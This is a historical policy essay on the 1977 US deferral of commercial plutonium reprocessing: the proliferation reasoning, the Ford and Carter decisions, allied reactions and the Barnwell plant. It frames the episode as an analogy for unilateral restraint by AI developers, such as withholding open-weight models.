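# The 1977 US deferral of commercial plutonium reprocessing, the states that did not follow, and what it shows about unilateral restraint in AI

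## Reprocessing, plutonium and breeder reactors in the 1970s

Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and uranium in used reactor fuel, called spent fuel, from the radioactive waste. The plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would postpone commercial reprocessing indefinitely, partly in the hope that other countries would also avoid plutonium fuel. Britain, France and Japan went ahead anyway, but several countries without a commercial plant never acquired one.

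Carter's deferral was a case of unilateral design restraint, in which a state or developer forgoes a technically possible design because of its dangers, without a promise that others will do the same. A company or government that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar choice, such as whether to release a powerful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the leader holds back, do the followers hold back too, and if some do, is it because of the leader's example?

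### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, or forms of different mass. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily and can sustain a chain reaction. The other 99.3% is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, run on uranium enriched to about 3% uranium-235. Each uranium-235 atom that splits releases heat and a few neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more atoms, while others are absorbed by uranium-238 and turn it into uranium-239, which decays in two steps to plutonium-239. The reactors therefore produce plutonium even when they are run only to generate electricity.

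After several years, the fuel contains too little uranium-235 and too many fission products to be worth keeping in the reactor. Fission products are the fragments of split atoms, and they absorb neutrons. The used fuel is still about 96% uranium, with up to 1% plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*, an industry publication. Most of the rest is fission products, which give off intense radiation and heat, so operators first leave the fuel to cool in pools of water.

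The standard method for extracting plutonium from spent fuel is called PUREX. *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (2015), a survey by arms-control specialists for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, outlines the process. Remotely operated machinery chops up the fuel rods, and hot nitric acid dissolves their contents. Operators then mix the acid with an organic liquid, tributyl phosphate in kerosene, which separates from it as oil does from water. The plutonium and uranium move into the organic liquid, while the fission products stay in the acid. Once the two liquids have settled apart, operators repeat the cycle until they have recovered nearly all of the plutonium and uranium. Further steps separate out the plutonium and convert it to plutonium dioxide, which a fuel factory can blend with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) for ordinary reactors.

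### Why separation matters

The radiation from spent fuel makes the plutonium inside it very hard to steal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study for the US Congress, called a scheme to steal spent fuel and extract its plutonium "just barely credible". To get 10 kg of plutonium, a gang would have to take about 1.4 tonnes of spent fuel, or three fuel assemblies from a common type of reactor, and keep it cooled and shielded during transport. Some members would have to accept a radiation dose that might kill them. The gang would then need several months in one place to separate the plutonium chemically, during an intense search.

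Separated plutonium has no such barrier. Its main danger to health comes from inhaling small particles, as Bell (1977) explained in *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, so a thief could carry it off in a closed container. The plutonium dioxide that leaves a reprocessing plant can be used in an explosive without further chemical processing.

For a government, having separated plutonium instead of spent fuel mainly saves time. A state with spent fuel but no reprocessing plant has to build one first, and inspectors have a good chance of noticing missing fuel because they can count the large assemblies. A state with a commercial plant can seize the plutonium stored there. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that such a state could then have a working bomb in days or weeks if it had secretly prepared the other parts.

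The number of bombs that a stock of plutonium could yield depends on the amount assumed per bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg. This is roughly the amount with which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is neither a critical mass nor the least that a bomb needs, as Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The figure goes back to provisional guidelines for planning inspections that an advisory group proposed in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, which would double every count below.

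By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, a large reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts discharged about 31 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, containing about 240 kg of plutonium. Without the oxygen, which the industry usually leaves out, that is about 27 tonnes of uranium, with plutonium at a little under 1%. A rounder estimate of 20 to 25 tonnes of fuel at 1% gives 200 to 250 kg. At 8 kg per bomb, 240 kg a year is enough for 30 bombs.

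A reprocessing plant that handles 1,500 tonnes of such fuel a year, at the top of the range of design capacities that the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists, would serve about 55 of these reactors. (The United States had 64 commercial nuclear plants operating in May 1977, by Bell's count.) At 1% plutonium, the plant would separate 15 tonnes a year, enough for 1,875 bombs. At the slightly lower concentration in the congressional study, it would separate about 13 tonnes, enough for 1,650 bombs. The plutonium moves through the plant in solution, so inspectors have to measure it, and an error of one part in a thousand over a year comes to 13 to 15 kg, more than a bomb's worth. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that bookkeeping alone could not catch a slow diversion in time. Inspectors would also need cameras, seals and detectors at the exits.

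Plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, although many people at the time believed it was too impure. About a quarter of it consists of heavier isotopes, and neutrons from one of them can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. American weapon designers quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials put the assured yield of a simple bomb made from such material at one or a few thousand tonnes of TNT, which is far less than the Nagasaki bomb but enough to wreck the centre of a city.

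A better objection is that no state with nuclear weapons in 1977 had got its material from commercial power plants. Each had built facilities specifically to make it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many developing countries could do the same on a small scale, with a reactor and a crude reprocessing plant making 10 kg of plutonium a year for several tens of millions of dollars. So governments could still have built a bomb without commercial reprocessing, but it would have taken longer, and they would have had more trouble explaining what their plants were for.

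### The expected shortage of uranium

Planners accepted these risks because they thought uranium would run short. When the first nuclear power stations opened around 1960, the industry expected rapid growth and knew of only limited deposits of cheap ore. As late as 1975, IAEA analysts warned that all known and estimated uranium costing less than $30 a pound would be used up by about 2000. Ordinary reactors draw most of their energy from the scarce uranium-235 and leave nearly all the uranium-238 unused.

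The breeder reactor was the proposed solution. It surrounds plutonium fuel with uranium-238 and makes more plutonium than it consumes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that a breeder gets about a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of natural uranium as an ordinary reactor does. Most designs used molten sodium as the coolant, because water slows neutrons and breeding works best with fast ones. Breeders depend on reprocessing. The first ones would need plutonium from the spent fuel of ordinary reactors to start up, and after that each breeder's own fuel would have to be reprocessed to recover the plutonium it had bred. Under this plan, the reprocessing plants of the 1960s and 1970s were the first step toward a fleet of breeders, which planners expected to build in large numbers from the 1990s.

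Beyond price, breeders appealed to countries with little coal, oil or uranium because a breeder that refuels itself needs no foreign supplier. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had just shown Japan and western Europe the danger of depending on imported fuel. But this independence worried people concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons, because a state that could fuel its own reactors had less to fear from a fuel embargo if it broke its promises not to build them.

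The forecast proved wrong. Prospectors found far more cheap uranium, the growth of nuclear power stalled, and breeders were expensive and unreliable. The economics were already in doubt by 1976, before most of this had happened. *Nuclear Policy Review* (Fri, 1976), a memorandum to President Gerald Ford from the head of a White House review, estimated that recycling plutonium could save at most 2% of the cost of generating electricity in the United States. It also acknowledged that recycling could extend the American fuel supply for existing reactors by half, which would matter a lot if nobody found more uranium.

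### American encouragement

The United States had done much to interest other countries in plutonium fuel before it asked them to avoid it. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), Eisenhower regarded the American lead as a "wasting asset" because other nations would eventually acquire nuclear technology on their own. The United States should therefore get political, commercial and military benefit from its lead while it had one. One official spoke of an "Atomic Marshall Plan" for the world. There was also a security argument, since the United States could make countries that bought its reactors and fuel accept inspections.

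The United States at first treated reprocessing as a normal part of nuclear power. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, announced a programme to bring private companies into reprocessing (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, 2008). Through the 1960s the commission promoted the breeder reactor as the answer to scarce uranium. By the end of 1976 the United States had exported 1,115 kg of plutonium to 38 countries, largely for research, though it had stopped sharing technical information on reprocessing in 1972.

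Washington also held consent rights over much of the fuel it had sold, which let it approve or refuse reprocessing, and it gave consent freely. In 1976 Switzerland, Spain and Japan asked permission to send spent fuel of American origin to western Europe for reprocessing. The responsible agency approved all three requests on 30 December. Bell found little or no background information in the public files, and no sign that officials had checked the claim that reactors would otherwise have to shut down. The approval letters did not make clear whether the agency had agreed to the reprocessing or only to the shipping.

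The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned the exchange of technology for inspections into international law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article IV does not mention reprocessing, and the treaty does not forbid it. A member could lawfully build a reprocessing plant, accumulate separated plutonium under inspection, and then withdraw on three months' notice. Any American attempt to keep plutonium from other countries would therefore conflict with a promise the United States had made.

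### What had changed by 1976

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Indian engineers had separated it in a small reprocessing plant they had built themselves. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected neither the reactor nor the plant. The plutonium had not been diverted from commercial power, but Washington was shocked because India had justified separating it mainly as preparation for breeder reactors, which American experts had been recommending to everyone. Fri told Ford that India could not have made its explosive without the reprocessing plant.

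Meanwhile, exporters had begun to offer reprocessing plants, and by 1976 Brazil and Pakistan had contracts to buy them. Fri thought commercial rivalry contributed, because a supplier could include a reprocessing plant to win an order for reactors. The American share of the reactor market had fallen from 80% to 55% as other suppliers entered, and American firms had made almost no significant sales in the past year. The United States still dominated uranium enrichment, but it had taken no new orders since mid-1974, so it could not promise fuel even to a country that agreed to do without plutonium.

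American policy now had to deal with two groups of countries. Industrial allies such as Britain, France, West Germany and Japan had already committed money and energy plans to reprocessing, and they could supply one another if the Americans withdrew. South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, among others, had no commercial plant, and some of them depended on the United States for their defence. The United States had no commercial reprocessing plant in operation either. One in New York State had closed in 1972, and a much larger one at Barnwell, South Carolina, under construction since 1970, was still awaiting a decision by federal regulators on whether to allow plutonium fuel.

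## What the United States decided in 1976 and 1977, and whom it hoped to influence

Before Carter took office, Ford's advisers had argued about whether American restraint would change what other countries did. Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy in July 1976. In September, Scowcroft, his national security adviser, Cannon, his domestic policy adviser, and Lynn, his budget director, sent him a secret memorandum, *Nuclear Policy*, with four options. They reported that every adviser wanted some change. The advisers disagreed about how to weigh energy against the spread of weapons, and about whether the United States still sold enough fuel and reactors to persuade other countries not to reprocess.

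### The four options put to Ford

| Option | At home | Abroad | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep assuming that industry will reprocess, with limited research aid | Keep resisting the spread of reprocessing, without a major new effort | Nobody |
| 2 | Keep encouraging reprocessing, and help pay for a commercial-scale demonstration | Accept that reprocessing will spread, but work much harder to limit it | Commerce Department; Friedersdorf (relations with Congress); Marsh (presidential counsellor), who would settle for option 3 |
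| 3 | Go ahead only if safety, safeguards and economic benefits are clear; run a demonstration as an experiment | Apply the same test to everyone, with the stronger efforts of option 2 | State and Defense Departments; both federal energy agencies; Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn; Ford's science adviser, legal counsel and chief economist |
| 4 | Renounce reprocessing and look for ways to use spent fuel without separating plutonium | Oppose reprocessing everywhere and urge others to renounce it | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; Council on Environmental Quality; Environmental Protection Agency |

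Under option 2, the United States would have opposed reprocessing abroad while spending more than $1 billion on it at home by 1985. Part of the money would have gone to start up the Barnwell plant, so Ford could be accused of bailing out its owners, Allied Chemical, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch Shell. Scowcroft and his colleagues expected Brazil and Pakistan to go ahead with their plants anyway.

The foreign-policy case for options 3 and 4 was that they would make the American position less hypocritical. Either might help persuade South Korea, Pakistan, Taiwan and Iran, which the advisers called "sensitive countries", not to acquire reprocessing plants, because those countries could no longer complain that the Americans were denying them a benefit while enjoying it themselves. The memorandum makes this argument in identical words under both options, so the advisers apparently did not expect full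 renunciation to win over more of these countries than a conditional delay would.

The advisers wrote that even fully renouncing reprocessing would be unlikely to dissuade France, West Germany or Britain from their current plans. At home, private companies would abandon reprocessing, utilities might order fewer reactors, and the government might have to give up the breeder reactor. The United States would be trading a known technology for unproven alternatives. However, the advisers thought reprocessing "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years, so a delay would do little harm.

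Support for option 4 was weaker than it appears in the table. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency had picked it from an earlier draft that did not contain option 3, and was out of town when the final version was circulated.

The State Department thought giving up reprocessing could reduce American influence. In its *Positions on Nuclear Policy Report to the President* (1976), it agreed that a decisive American move toward plutonium fuel might make national reprocessing look "more respectable and more economically attractive" elsewhere. But it also wanted a few supplier countries to reprocess fuel for everyone else under international controls, and without a plant of its own, the United States might have less to offer in negotiations over this arrangement. The department thought the damage to foreign perceptions from a small, openly experimental American programme would be acceptable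 if other governments found the wider policy credible.

The department's main idea was to offer other countries fuel in exchange for restraint, which did not require their governments to admire what the United States did at home. A country that gave up its own reprocessing and enrichment plants could exchange American-supplied spent fuel for fresh fuel on attractive terms. A country that would not renounce such plants, but was not building any and put its spent fuel into international storage, could get guaranteed enrichment at market prices. If a country refused these restraints, the United States would insist on an option to buy the spent fuel back.

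Ford initialled option 3.

### Ford's conditional delay

Ford announced the policy on 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election. Carter had been campaigning on the subject since at least May, when he told an audience at the United Nations that the spread of reactors could mean the spread of nuclear weapons. Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, describes Carter as the only presidential candidate who made nuclear issues an integral part of an energy policy. When reporters asked about the timing of the announcement, Ford's staff answered that the review had run on its own schedule and that they had needed several weeks to consult other governments.

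In the White House's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976), Ford declared that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step". He said it should go ahead only if there was sound reason to think that the world could overcome the risk of nuclear proliferation, and he told federal agencies to delay domestic commercial reprocessing until then. He asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years, and offered binding letters of intent to supply fuel to customers that accepted restraints. The United States would immediately stop supplying fuel to any country that broke a safeguards agreement with it. Research on the breeder reactor would continue as before, with no decision on commercial use before 1986.

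The delay gave up little in the short term. Rossin, a critic of the later Carter policy, argued in an account for the American broadcaster PBS that everyone involved already knew Barnwell would start late. Hearings on the environmental effects of plutonium fuel could easily take two years, and the government had not yet designed its part of the plant, which was to prepare the waste for disposal.

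In the White House's *Press Conference of Robert W. Fri* (1976), a reporter asked why Ford did not give up reprocessing completely and ask other countries to do the same. Fri, who had led the review, replied that the dangers were serious but might be solvable, and that the government should find out whether they were before making a final decision. He added, "we cannot dictate to other nations". Charles Robinson of the State Department said more bluntly that the United States could do "all of the moral posturing in the world", but it had no monopoly on nuclear technology or fuel. Robinson was optimistic about a joint halt to exports, though no government had yet agreed to one and the State Department had not made a definite proposal.

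Ford also welcomed decisions by South Korea and Taiwan to forgo reprocessing, which the United States had "firmly opposed" in both places. Both decisions came before Ford announced any restraint at home, so the American example cannot have caused them. It could still have helped keep them in place, or weakened the arguments of officials in either country who wanted to reopen the question.

Martinez argues that Carter linked domestic reprocessing to the spread of weapons, while Nixon and Ford generally kept the two subjects apart. That is a fair account of the campaign, but by October 1976 Ford had linked them too. Fri told reporters that Ford's statement harmonised foreign and domestic policy for the first time. But part of the bureaucracy did not go along. Martinez quotes a post-election *Los Angeles Times* editorial complaining that the energy research agency had persuaded budget officials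 to support $12 million of spending that conflicted with the statement.

### Carter's directive and the seven points

Carter set out the new policy in Presidential Directive 8 (PD-8), a memorandum to senior officials dated 24 March 1977. A copy is attached to *PRC Option's Paper re Non-Proliferation* (Oplinger, 1980), a memorandum by a National Security Council staff member who remarked that people "tend to forget and love to ignore" the directive. Carter aimed to keep states without nuclear weapons from developing or using technologies that gave them direct access to plutonium or other bomb material, and to minimize the world's accumulation of such material.

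Under Carter's policy, the United States would seek "a pause among all nations in sensitive nuclear developments" while governments studied alternative ways of fuelling reactors. The United States would also defer its own commercial reprocessing indefinitely, redesign its breeder programme and offer other countries help with fuel and storage. Carter did not make the American deferral conditional on other countries agreeing to pause.

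Two weeks later, on 7 April, Carter (1977), in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, announced seven decisions:

1. The United States would defer commercial reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium indefinitely. Barnwell would get neither federal encouragement nor federal money for its completion as a reprocessing plant.
2. The breeder programme would give priority to other designs, and commercial breeders would come later.
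3. Research money would shift to fuel cycles that did not give direct access to bomb material.
4. The United States would expand its capacity to enrich uranium, for domestic and foreign customers.
5. Carter would ask Congress for the power to sign fuel contracts with other countries and guarantee delivery.
6. The embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology would continue.
7. Talks with suppliers and customers would continue, and would explore an international evaluation of the fuel cycle.

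Only the first two decisions required Americans to give up or postpone something they had planned. The fourth and fifth were offers to foreign customers, and the sixth was a restriction on them that Ford had already imposed.

Carter ended federal support for finishing Barnwell but stopped nothing else outright. He indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing, plutonium recycling and the commercial breeder. Ordinary nuclear power and breeder research continued. Some newspapers described a broader halt. The *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in *America moves to limit nuclear fuel* (1977), reported that Carter had "outlawed" the extraction of plutonium and halted work on the fast breeder. Further down, the same article quoted Carter as expecting breeder research to go on experimentally, "but not move nearly so rapidly toward commercial use".

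Carter's largest change from Ford's policy was in the reasoning. Ford had left the value of reprocessing open and proposed to evaluate it, possibly with a demonstration plant. Carter declared that the United States had learned from its own experience that nuclear power could be economic without reprocessing. Other governments could read Ford's policy as a wait for better safeguards, but Carter was also telling them that they did not need the plutonium.

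### What counted as following

PD-8 called for a pause among all nations, but Carter asked for much less when he spoke to reporters on 7 April. In these remarks, published with the written statement as *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977), he said he was "not trying to impose our will" on countries such as Japan, France, Britain and Germany, which already operated reprocessing plants. He said they had a special need because they lacked oil. He hoped and believed they would join the United States in some worldwide understanding of the danger. According to the *Press*, Carter also said he would urge such countries not to sell reprocessing plants to others.

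Carter asked the allies to keep reprocessing technology to themselves and asked countries without plants to forgo it. The United States would supply those countries with enough enriched uranium that they would not have to reprocess, and new contracts would remove the pressure on countries that "do not now have this capability".

Carter grouped Japan and West Germany loosely with Britain and France. Japan's plant at Tokai had not yet started up and needed American consent to do so, so Carter was describing as already done something his own government could still refuse. Unlike Britain and France, West Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, so they fell within the first aim of PD-8.

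Allied reprocessing counted as a failure by the standard of the directive, but hardly at all by the standard that Carter gave the press. The directive can be reconciled with his remarks if the pause meant a temporary halt to new projects, which would let existing plants run. But the allies were planning new projects, and their plants would add to the stock of separated plutonium that PD-8 was supposed to keep small. In a later speech, Carter again judged progress by the number of countries that might get the bomb. He said there was new hope that "strict control over reprocessing plants" and a long delay in moving to plutonium could keep that number from growing.

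Some of Carter's officials thought the two audiences could not be kept apart. Oplinger argued in 1980 that although none of the European countries or Japan was a proliferation threat, their plans would set "an extremely influential example in the rest of the world". If so, the American example competed with one set by several other rich countries. Oplinger added that countries that had spent heavily on breeders would want to recover the money by exporting them. He was fighting a proposal to relax pressure on the allies, and he cited no country that had copied them.

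### What foreign governments had already told Washington

Carter's milder tone on 7 April may partly reflect foreign governments' reactions to the planned policy, which American diplomats had shown them in advance. A summary of the reactions, drafted on 4 April, went to the deputy secretary of state the next day with a covering memorandum from Mink (1977), in *State Department Views on the Partial Response to PD-8*. No document shows that the reactions changed Carter's wording, but he could not have been surprised by the allies' objections.

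The main industrial allies rejected the premise that reprocessing could wait:

- **Bonn:** The West German chancellor called reprocessing essential and asked the United States to decide nothing alone before full consultations. If it wanted new international rules, it should propose them as an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The policy should respect Article IV and existing agreements, and should not discriminate.
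- **Paris:** The French foreign minister called reprocessing a vital necessity. France would study alternative fuel cycles only if the study included reprocessing.
- **Tokyo:** The minister for science and technology found the American approach too abrupt. He also invoked Article IV, and warned against discrimination between states with and without nuclear weapons.
- **London:** A senior Foreign Office official said that flat American opposition would cause serious problems, because Britain needed reprocessing to handle its waste and for economic reasons. Britain wanted guaranteed fuel supplies and supported the evaluation.

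The Commission of the European Communities agreed with them, arguing that Europe's energy needs differed from America's and required both reprocessing and breeder reactors. In Rome, the prime minister stressed Italy's need for energy autonomy.

Canada's external affairs minister welcomed the policy, especially on reprocessing. Sweden's foreign minister was highly supportive, and Yugoslavia offered strong general support. But Canada had favoured a tougher line on reprocessing than other suppliers in 1976, according to Scowcroft and colleagues, so its approval reflected a view it already held and does not show that the American decision changed anyone's mind.

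The State Department summary contains little about the countries the 1976 memorandum had identified as open to persuasion. It has no entry for South Korea or Taiwan. Pakistan's reply was "non-substantive", and Brazil's had not arrived. Only Iran gave a substantive answer. The Shah wanted guaranteed access to enriched fuel and supported a study of alternatives, but thought the breeder looked like the only economically viable course. Just before the announcement, Carter's government had detailed evidence that the allies disagreed, but almost none about whether its restraint would influence other countries.

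The director general of the IAEA warned that if the United States applied its approach internationally, it could undercut the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lead countries that no longer trusted foreign suppliers to build sensitive plants sooner. The State Department raised a related risk in its comments for the White House, warning that strict export conditions could drive customers to sellers with looser rules. It also warned that the proposed evaluation would achieve nothing without willing partners, several of whom had made reprocessing and the breeder a condition of taking part.

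### How American restraint was supposed to work

The theory of influence had three parts, and each had a weakness that officials or foreign governments had pointed out by April 1977.

One aim of the deferral was to remove the charge of hypocrisy. A South Korean or Pakistani minister could hardly accept that reprocessing was too dangerous for his country while American companies were doing it for profit. But removing that objection could influence only a government whose complaint about unfairness was sincere, since one that wanted plutonium for a bomb would still have wanted it. Carter also accepted that allies with reprocessing plants would keep using them, which left the unfairness in place between other countries. Pakistan could now point to France or Japan instead. West German and Japanese leaders had already made discrimination one of their main objections, and Belgium's prime minister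 complained that states with nuclear weapons had a technical advantage over Belgian industry.

The deferral was also meant to signal that plutonium was unnecessary. The United States had more experience with nuclear power than any other country and a large sum at stake in the breeder. If it decided to wait, engineers and finance ministers elsewhere might conclude that reprocessing was a poor investment. The signal would be more credible than argument alone because the American nuclear industry was bearing a cost. But Carter weakened it by admitting that the United States had coal and oil that other countries lacked. The United States could therefore do without plutonium even if plutonium was a good investment for Japan. The European Commission's reply made the same point about Europe.

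The remaining part offered fuel in exchange for restraint. If countries reprocessed because they feared running out of uranium, a supplier could remove that reason by guaranteeing deliveries. This part came closest to what foreign governments said they wanted, and British and Iranian officials both asked for such guarantees. The State Department was trying this with Brazil, hoping to offer assured fuel if the Brazilians gave up reprocessing and enrichment, "or more likely just reprocessing".

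However, the guarantees did not yet exist. Carter announced them more than three weeks before 1 May, the deadline PD-8 had set for officials to work out how the United States could offer them, and Congress still had to pass the legislation. Trust was also a problem, because a customer that gave up its own plant would depend on its supplier for decades, and the United States was then changing the terms on which it supplied fuel. The State Department had warned in 1976 that customers would become less willing to rely on American fuel if Washington added conditions after signing a contract, and that fuel offers made without the other suppliers could look like an attempt to capture their markets. *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*, a later article, lists sudden policy shifts and long-standing distrust of American economic motives among the reasons the French and British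 remained unpersuaded.

Carter combined example and fuel offers with restrictions on nuclear exports. The *Fact Sheet on the Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977* (1977), which the White House issued on 27 April, described the policy as a blend of denials, controls and incentives, and said there was "no such thing as an effective unilateral non-proliferation policy". The United States would refuse to export reprocessing plants. It would also insist on consent rights over the fuel it exported and, in new agreements, over material that a country produced with American equipment. A country that tested a bomb or broke its safeguards agreement would lose American supplies unless the president made an exception.

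Martinez sees the policy as a turn from coalition-building to a principled and highly public stance. The public stance was new, but the seven points and the fact sheet committed the United States to keep negotiating with suppliers and customers. The deferral was unilateral, but the rest of the package depended on other governments.

This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the American example. A country that decided against a reprocessing plant after 1977 might have been impressed by American restraint, but it might equally have been unable to buy a plant, or afraid of losing its fuel supply or American military protection. The allies provide a somewhat cleaner test, because Carter said publicly that he had no wish to force them, but the United States still held consent rights over much of their reprocessing business. Oplinger estimated in 1980 that these rights covered more than half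 of the spent fuel that the planned British and French plants could reprocess, and nearly all of the fuel for a large plant planned in Japan.

### The international evaluation

Carter wanted the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) to find fuel cycles that would give countries nuclear energy without material for bombs. He proposed it in conjunction with France, Japan and other allies, according to Tudda in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, the official documentary history. More than thirty nations took part over almost three years, and in Rossin's account for PBS they found "no new magic answer". The study gave American officials one argument for treating the two audiences differently. *Non-Proliferation Planning Assumptions*, a draft memorandum to Carter from April 1980, cited INFCE as recognising that breeders made sense only for countries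 with large electricity grids and well-developed nuclear programmes.

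## What happened to the restraint inside the United States

Most of what the United States gave up in April 1977 was the nearly complete reprocessing plant at Barnwell. Its owner, Allied-General Nuclear Services, was a partnership of Allied Chemical and two oil companies, which had expected to reprocess fuel from power stations all over the country. The plant had cost $362 million by the time they were preparing to close it, according to the magazine article *Nuclear White Elephant* (Stucker, 1982).

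### Barnwell before the deferral

The government had worked hard to get the plant built. Judge Yannello, who later heard the owners' claim for compensation, recounted this history in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. In 1967 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission offered South Carolina land from the Savannah River Plant, a federal site that made plutonium for weapons. The commission also gave a predecessor of the partnership a contract to manage a federal nuclear plant in Idaho, so that Allied could learn the business. As late as April 1976, another federal agency agreed to lend the owners uranium for the start-up.

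The owners needed one permit to build and another to operate. They got the first in December 1970 and started construction two months later. In July 1971 an appeals court struck down many of the commission's environmental rules, which raised the question of whether construction should stop until the commission had properly reviewed the project. The owners asked to continue, and the commission agreed but told them to proceed "at their own risk", a phrase the Justice Department later used against them in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988).

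The operating licence was then delayed because the commission decided in February 1974 that it could not permit large-scale reprocessing anywhere until it had written an environmental impact statement for the whole industry. It published a draft that August, and the president's Council on Environmental Quality objected that the draft did not properly analyse the theft of plutonium. In November 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing that year, promised a full study of plutonium security. It hoped to license some plants in the meantime, but in 1976 an appeals court ruled that interim commercial licences would break environmental law.

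So Barnwell had no licence, and no quick way to get one, before Ford or Carter asked anyone to wait.

### How the deferral stopped the plant

According to Frontline's *Presidential Actions*, Carter had promised in a September 1976 speech to stop Barnwell until it was needed and safe, and then to let it run only under multinational control. But the licence decision belonged to the NRC, an independent agency. After the April announcement, the NRC asked for the president's views, and the White House replied that ending the proceedings would help his policy abroad. On 23 December 1977 the NRC dropped the impact statement and most of the licence applications for plutonium recycling. It promised to reconsider after two studies of alternative fuel cycles, which it expected to take about two years.

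The owners sued and lost. In 1979 the appeals court held that the NRC could pause licensing for foreign policy reasons but could not put off a decision indefinitely. If an applicant met the rules, the NRC would have to grant the licence or find that the plant endangered security or public health.

When the studies were finished in 1980, the White House repeated its objections, and the NRC asked the public whether to reopen the proceedings. According to the Justice Department, no applicant for a reprocessing licence responded, while Yannello reports that Allied-General did, but only to ask for more time. By then the company was trying to sell the plant to the government.

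Legally, the restraint at home consisted of a presidential policy and an agency's pause. Congress had never prohibited commercial reprocessing, so a new president could reverse the policy with a speech. Carter had refused to pay to complete Barnwell as a reprocessing plant, but the government still spent about $100 million on research there between 1977 and 1983.

### The Clinch River breeder

Carter had less success with the breeder. The Clinch River project in Tennessee was to be a demonstration breeder reactor, the step between experimental reactors and commercial ones. Carter wanted to cancel it, but Congress wanted it built. In November 1977 he vetoed a bill authorising the energy research budget. The Congressional Research Service judged that this veto, more than the April announcement, blocked the legal authority to build a breeder and a reprocessing plant. But Congress kept funding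 Clinch River, and contractors kept designing the reactor and ordering parts throughout Carter's term, although they could not start building.

Carter tried for four years to cancel the breeder reactor and failed. Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, ordered the government to complete it. By then its rising cost had turned many fiscal conservatives against it, and they joined the environmentalists who had opposed it all along. On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against the money to finish it, which ended the project.

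### Why lifting the ban produced no plant

Reagan announced on 8 October 1981 that he was "lifting the indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing. He promised to remove regulatory obstacles and asked private companies to take the lead (Reagan Library, 1981).

The companies wanted a buyer for the plutonium, and an earlier draft of the statement, leaked in September, would have given them one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb* (1981) described a pledge to make reprocessing economical by having the government buy the plutonium for its breeder programme. The final statement offered only a study of whether the government could buy plutonium this way, at a price no higher than the cost of making its own. Even that prospect depended on the breeder programme, which lost its main project two years later.

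Allied wrote to the energy secretary on 15 October, a week after Reagan's announcement. It had concluded that reprocessing was commercially impractical and that Barnwell could not go ahead as a private venture, so it halted the project.

Stucker explains why no one else took over Barnwell. The owners had been trying to sell it to the government for two years, but Reagan and his budget director had already refused in March. Even a buyer who got the plant for nothing would have had to spend at least another $710 million to complete it, almost twice what the owners had spent. Electricity companies were running out of room to store spent fuel, but they did not want the plant. They blamed the "uncertainty and unreliability" of government policy and the nuclear industry's poor finances. Bechtel, the engineering firm that had designed Barnwell, suggested forming a consortium to run it, but would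 probably have wanted a guaranteed licence, federal loan guarantees and a law committing the country to reprocessing for the long term.

Bechtel's conditions show one way the deferral continued to affect commercial reprocessing after its repeal. Reagan could withdraw Carter's policy, but he could not prevent the next president from restoring it, and a reprocessing plant needs decades to earn back its cost.

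The rest of the industry that reprocessing depended on was missing too. Government lawyers pointed out in the compensation case that somebody would have had to build casks to carry the spent fuel and factories to make the plutonium into MOX fuel. Each reactor that used the fuel would have needed an amended licence. Barnwell had to solidify its liquid waste within five years and send it to a federal repository within ten, but the government did not expect to open a repository before the late 1990s.

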